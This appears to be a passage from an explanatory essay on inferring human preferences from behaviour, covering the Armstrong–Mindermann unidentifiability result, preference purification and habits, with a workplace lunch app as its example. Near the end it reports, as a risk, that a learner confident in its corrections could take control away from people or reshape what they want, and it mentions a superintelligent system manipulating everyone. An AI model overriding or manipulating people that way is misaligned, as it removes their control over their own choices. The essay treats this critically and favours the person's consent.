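Habits are harder to insert into a log, but simulated people could help. Bao and colleagues gave their simulated people habits from a collection of 571 everyday behaviours, each tied to a trigger. Because the program's weights on habit and planning are known, a company could check a learner's guesses about what caused a behaviour against the real cause. However, the simulated habits exist from the start instead of growing out of earlier choices, so a learner that did well on them might still fail to work out what a real person liked when a habit began.

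### Asking the person

When the records fit several explanations, the learner can ask the person. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the learner does. Suppose the learner is 70% sure that an employee prefers soup, and the employee values their preferred dish at one euro more than the alternative. If the employee eats whatever is preset, presetting soup costs them an average of 30 cents per lunch. If people answer such questions correctly nine times out of ten, following the answer reduces the average cost to 10 cents, which saves four euros over 20 lunches.

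If the learner is already 95% sure that the employee prefers soup, asking the same question can't change its choice. Even after the answer "sandwich", the probability of soup would be 68%, so the learner would still preset soup. To change its choice, it would need a more reliable answer, perhaps from letting the employee taste both.

Merker and colleagues tested their robot's questions on 12 people, who compared pairs of movements by an arm carrying a coffee mug. Each person answered ten questions per task. The robot learned preferences more accurately when it treated the neglected feature as unknown or told people which feature to focus on, and most accurately when it did both. But the researchers had assigned the participants their preferences, such as keeping the mug away from the laptop. The study therefore shows that the robot can recover preferences people have in mind, but not how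 well the method works when they are unsure.

Telling people what to focus on made the questions easier and reduced the workload they reported, but it also changed what their answers meant. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. In simulations with a single neglected feature, this guidance helped at first, but the robot's performance declined as the questions continued because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. Likewise, if the lunch app asks an employee to compare two curries by spiciness alone, it won't learn whether they would pay a euro more for the milder one.

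Choosing between two movements took much less physical effort than guiding the arm by hand, which a different group had done in an earlier study. The difference in overall workload was smaller and could have been due to chance. People still have to think about the options, and if the questions come too often, they may start tapping the first answer, so the data would also reflect this new habit. The app could detect this by occasionally repeating a question with the dishes in the opposite order.

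Asking people questions can't fully replace recording their behaviour because, as Morewedge and colleagues point out, people often can't explain their preferences. The learner should also store the wording and time of each question, because an employee who chooses salad in a morning survey may want soup by noon.

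## Why the cues need assumptions about human rationality

An employee who opens the menu, changes the preset sandwich to soup and pays two euros extra clearly seems to want soup. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner cannot use behaviour alone to rule out the absurd alternative that the employee hates soup and is very bad at avoiding it.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Their proof divides a person into a reward, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

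p(R) = π

The learner's task is to infer R. To give it the best possible chance, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already has the human's whole policy. In the lunch app, it could predict what the employee would order at any price, under any preset and after any change of recipe, and how they would answer any question. A devaluation test would therefore add no information.

Even so, it cannot work out R, because every possible reward fits the policy if the planner ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour. The table shows three extreme explanations of the lunch record and a more plausible one.

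| Planner | Reward | What the employee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 for each thing they do, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what they do |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Perverse, always choosing the worst option | −1 for each thing they do, 0 for anything else | To do anything else |
| Sensible, but inattentive when busy | A moderate liking for soup | Soup, on most days |

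If the last row specifies the inattention in enough detail, all four make the same predictions. This is a more serious problem than not knowing β. In that case the learner could tell whether the employee liked soup, though not how much, but here it can't tell which lunch they like better. Whatever an assistant does with this knowledge, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under at least one of the possible rewards.

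### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.

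A programmer who has the policy can turn it into any of the first three rows with a few more lines, such as "score 1 for whatever this program does". So for any pair (p, R) that fits,

K(extreme pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. The extreme explanations are always among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so every sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and is bad at getting it.

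The sensible explanation is probably longer than the extreme ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to include the size of the effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. A proof would need a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and finding one would largely solve the problem.

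The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long, but they would have to already know that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

### What this means for the cues

An employee who takes the lift to get soup because the stairwell is locked seems to want the soup. That conclusion assumes that people who get round obstacles usually want what is on the other side. Someone who planned equally well but pursued outcomes they hated would also take the lift, even if they hated soup.

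The devaluation test also needs an assumption, because it treats the employee's rating of the new soup as better evidence of preference than their orders. But the rating is also behaviour, and a perfect planner might enjoy both eating the soup and giving it low marks. Similarly, a quick cancellation indicates a slip only if people don't enjoy ordering things and then cancelling them.

The cues are still useful once a learner assumes that people mostly pursue what they want and fail in familiar ways. It can then use the cues to infer which failure has probably occurred. The mixture model has such assumptions built into its description of what a habit or a default would lead someone to do. These assumptions come from how people interpret one another and could not have been learned from any number of lunch orders.

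### Preference as a stance

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that a person's preferences are an interpretation that observers adopt for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. The idea builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who takes that stance towards a chess program treats it as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The stance is justified if the predictions are good.

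Armstrong's preference stance instead aims to find out what someone wants in order to help them get it, and it allows for the person being irrational. Good predictions can't justify this stance, because the perverse explanation predicts just as well as the sensible one.

People rarely notice the difference. They predict others partly by imagining themselves in the same position, so attributing sensible desires makes prediction easier for them. An AI system that predicts people differently would not have this reason to settle on the same desires. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent system that could predict and manipulate everyone perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational.

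A reader called Veedrac objects that a person's preference for a happy life over one of agony is a fact about that person. Veedrac compares preference to temperature. Whether a scale gives higher numbers to hotter or colder things is an arbitrary choice in the model, but some things really are hotter than others.

Veedrac may well be right that liking is a real mental state, which would give a learner a reason to look for evidence other than behaviour. But it would not help a learner that sees only behaviour, because the proof concerns what such a learner can infer, whether or not liking is real.

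### Taking the assumptions from people

Armstrong is more optimistic about practice than about theory. People often agree about who is angry, or that being drunk impairs judgement, so they must share assumptions about how desires lead to behaviour. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes extracting these assumptions and giving them to the learner.

One reader replies that the assumptions are no easier to identify than the preferences. If someone calls a soup order a habit, the learner has to work out what they meant and whether they were thinking clearly, which is the original problem again. Armstrong agrees, but thinks looking inside the mind could solve both problems.

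Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's would beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. She makes the same call either way, but an observer who could follow her reasoning would know whether she wanted to win or lose, because she would rely on the cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second.

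For people, this would mean finding where the brain represents possible outcomes and marks them as better or worse. The same reader doubts that neuroscience can do this soon, and adds that when someone imagines a colleague's wishes, their brain represents those wishes too, and the learner must not mistake them for the person's own. The learner would also need to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they don't, but that people's attitudes to their own reflexes do.

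Shared judgement can also be wrong, since people often fail to recognise one another's habits and slips. A learner that copied people's assumptions would copy these mistakes, so it makes sense to use human judgement to rule out perverse planners and to measure the size of particular biases separately.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the more principled assumption that people make good use of limited time and thought. This assumption explains a habit as a way of saving the time and thought that planning takes, and gives more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. It excludes a perverse planner, which would put its limited thought into getting what it doesn't want. The assumption is a choice about how to interpret people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend it partly on the ethical grounds that it treats people as reasonable but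 allows for mistakes.

### Learning biases where the goal is known

A learner could also study how people go wrong on tasks where it already knows what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with 12 kinds of simulated agent that moved around grids containing rewards and penalties. Some agents saw only nearby rewards, some gave in to temptation on the way to a larger reward, and some misjudged the risk of slipping.

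A neural network first learned how an agent planned, using 7,000 examples with known rewards. It then used this to infer the rewards in 1,000 new grids. The researchers scored each inferred reward by how well a perfect planner pursuing it would do, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent plans as it did on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
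| The agent is close to rational, with details to be learned | 86.4% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Nothing about how rational the agent is | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. With the perfectly rational agent, that version predicted 72% of moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-rationality. The first version predicted better even though it learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

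Learning the biases helped, but it also lost some accuracy because a neural network only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed rationality, the score for the perfectly rational agent rose from 87% to 98%. The exact calculation also beat the network on all five agents that had a bias but no random noise, even though it wrongly assumed they were rational. On two of the noisy agents, however, it scored only about 9%, while the network scored 91% and 79%. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners need an approach between assuming particular biases and learning everything from data. Alanqary and colleagues' later model is one such approach. It specifies the kinds of mistake in advance and infers which one occurred.

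The lunch app could create tasks with known goals by having employees order for visitors who have said what they want. If a visitor asked for a sandwich and the preset soup arrived, the employee probably overlooked the preset. But the learner has to assume that employees want to give visitors the right lunch and are as careless with visitors' orders as with their own. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

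Knowing a person's other values can also help. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. A learner that knows Ben hates anchovies can infer that he probably meant to take the tuna. De Font-Reaulx argues that people's values are connected to each other in the same way that they are connected to actions, so someone who wants to avoid flu and believes in vaccination will want a vaccine. This assumes that people are rational in how their desires fit together as well as in what they do. That assumption is hard to apply to someone who wants Doritos and also wants to eat fewer of them.

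### Whether a rational chooser lies beneath the errors

These methods all treat errors as hiding a preference. Economists call attempts to remove such errors preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that this approach models people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside faulty psychological shells. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account they criticise, lists inertia, inattention, conformity, weakness of will and addiction among the flaws that distort preferences. A value learner that excludes defaults, slips, scripts and temptations uses much the same list.

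One objection is that removing the flaws in human reasoning may not leave a preference. In one experiment, students who had been given a mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't show which price is the mistake.

They also imagine an ordinary cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine a version of Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but otherwise the same feelings. This improved Joe knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but there may be no formula for weighing one against the other. If reasoning doesn't settle which to choose, he makes no error by taking whatever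 is at the front.

This criticism affects some exclusions more than others. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has made a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less. Pressing the wrong button by accident is just as uncontroversially a mistake. But an employee who follows the preset may have no settled ranking of soup and sandwiches, and the learner needs to be able to record that. Such a person isn't necessarily indifferent, because a ten-cent discount would settle the choice for someone who was.

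*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, an economist can correct someone's preferences without supposing that they have a flawless reasoner inside them. That answers the psychological objection, but there may be several ways to make Joe's attitudes fit together, and some of those ways would rank cake first.

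Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice they call regularisation, in which an analyst removes inconsistencies from a person's choices so that a model can use them, without claiming to have found what the person really wants. The learner's utility gap for soup is best understood as this kind of convenient summary, which the learner can use to choose tomorrow's preset but should expect to revise.

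Charlie Steiner goes further in *Humans aren't agents*, arguing that no single level of description contains a person's true values. A thermostat acts as if it wants the whole house warm, but if someone blocks the upstairs vents, it leaves them blocked and acts as if it wants only the downstairs warm. Neither is what it really wants. Likewise, a person who would have eaten fruit and vegetables in the distant past eats Doritos when they are available, and would seek heroin after being given it. Steiner concludes that an AI system may have to learn how people describe themselves and one another.

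One reader answers that anyone who builds an AI system to help them already wants something from it, so the builder needs the idea of wanting. Steiner agrees that people want things in the everyday sense. That sense may be enough for a lunch app, because the cooks only need to know what to make.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences shouldn't be the target, because people construct them from reasons and values, preferences change over time, and some options can't be ranked. They propose that an assistant should instead follow socially agreed standards for a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what the person wants, leave hard choices to them and sometimes put their values ahead of an immediate request. These standards give the assistant a sensible way to act when the evidence is unclear, but it still has to learn each user's preferences, which requires telling deliberate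 choices from mistakes.

### Temptation, addiction, routine and custom

The case for excluding temptation looks strongest when someone chooses differently in advance. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. Either choice could be the mistake. Hunger may have distorted the afternoon choice, but someone who has just eaten may also forget how much they will want a Mars bar next week.

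A learner has better grounds for discounting a choice if the person has tried to prevent it. The smart pantry's owner tried to do this by buying small bags. An employee who orders cake every Friday and looks forward to it has made no such attempt, so the learner should count the cake orders like any others.

The same test works for some addictions. Infante and colleagues concede that a conflict between two systems in the mind may reasonably describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. The test is less reliable for someone who has stopped trying to quit, since they may be content or have lost hope. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI system should do for a person who smokes only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. The system can tell them the facts before deciding what their smoking shows. If they still want to smoke once they understand the risk, the system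 has no false belief left to correct.

Routines that people endorse shouldn't count as malfunctions merely because they are automatic. Someone who runs every morning may never think about whether to go, but would be annoyed if an assistant booked a meeting at that time. They may have built the routine so that they wouldn't have to decide each day. The learner can ask them, when they are not about to run, whether they would keep the routine.

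Deference to custom is harder to judge because the observer's own culture affects the interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An employee who always lets older colleagues order first and takes what is left may look like a victim of conformity to one observer and a considerate person to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish following a norm because it is convenient from caring about the norm itself, as a feminist cares about equality. A learner that excluded all conformity would discard norms people care about along with those they follow for convenience. Some customs are oppressive, though, and people can come to want only what those customs allow them. We could check whether the employee still gives way when nobody would know, as with the manager's soup, but this would not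 settle the matter because someone who has accepted an unfair custom might also give way.

### Who decides that an act was a malfunction

The person who acted should normally be the first to judge whether the act expressed a preference, because they know things about it that the learner doesn't. Their answer isn't final, because it may depend on when and how the learner asks. But if the learner or its owner decides instead, they can dismiss any unwelcome choice as an error.

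Infante and colleagues compare this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child's wish for chocolate is real, not a mistake, and the parent openly overrules it. Describing an adult's choice as a mistake can make the same kind of interference look like help. A company that wants its staff to eat more fruit should tell them so rather than have the app record their cake orders as malfunctions.

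Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, because people are not fully rational, a learner confident in its corrections could serve their inferred preferences better by taking control away from them. It might also change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences is a poor standard because a system can meet it by shaping what people come to want.

Serving every impulse is no safer, as the smart pantry example showed. Suppose the lunch app is unsure whether an employee will regret a slice of cake. If serving a slice they regret is as bad for them as losing two euros, and refusing one they would have been glad of is as bad as losing three, then refusing is better only when the chance of regret is above 60%. This calculation leaves out what the app could learn by serving the cake. It could ask the next day whether the employee was glad of it,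 but if it refuses, it may never discover that it was wrong.

It helps to separate what the learner infers from what it is allowed to do. The app can treat a hurried cake order as weak evidence and still deliver the cake, because the employee asked for it. The app should need much stronger evidence before it presets cake for the following week or advertises it at three in the afternoon.

An employee who wants more help than this can ask for it in advance, for instance by telling the app not to accept cake orders before Friday. If they try to cancel the rule on Wednesday afternoon, the app could delay the change until the next morning, provided that they agreed to such delays when they set the rule. This favours the employee's morning judgement over their afternoon judgement, but with their consent.
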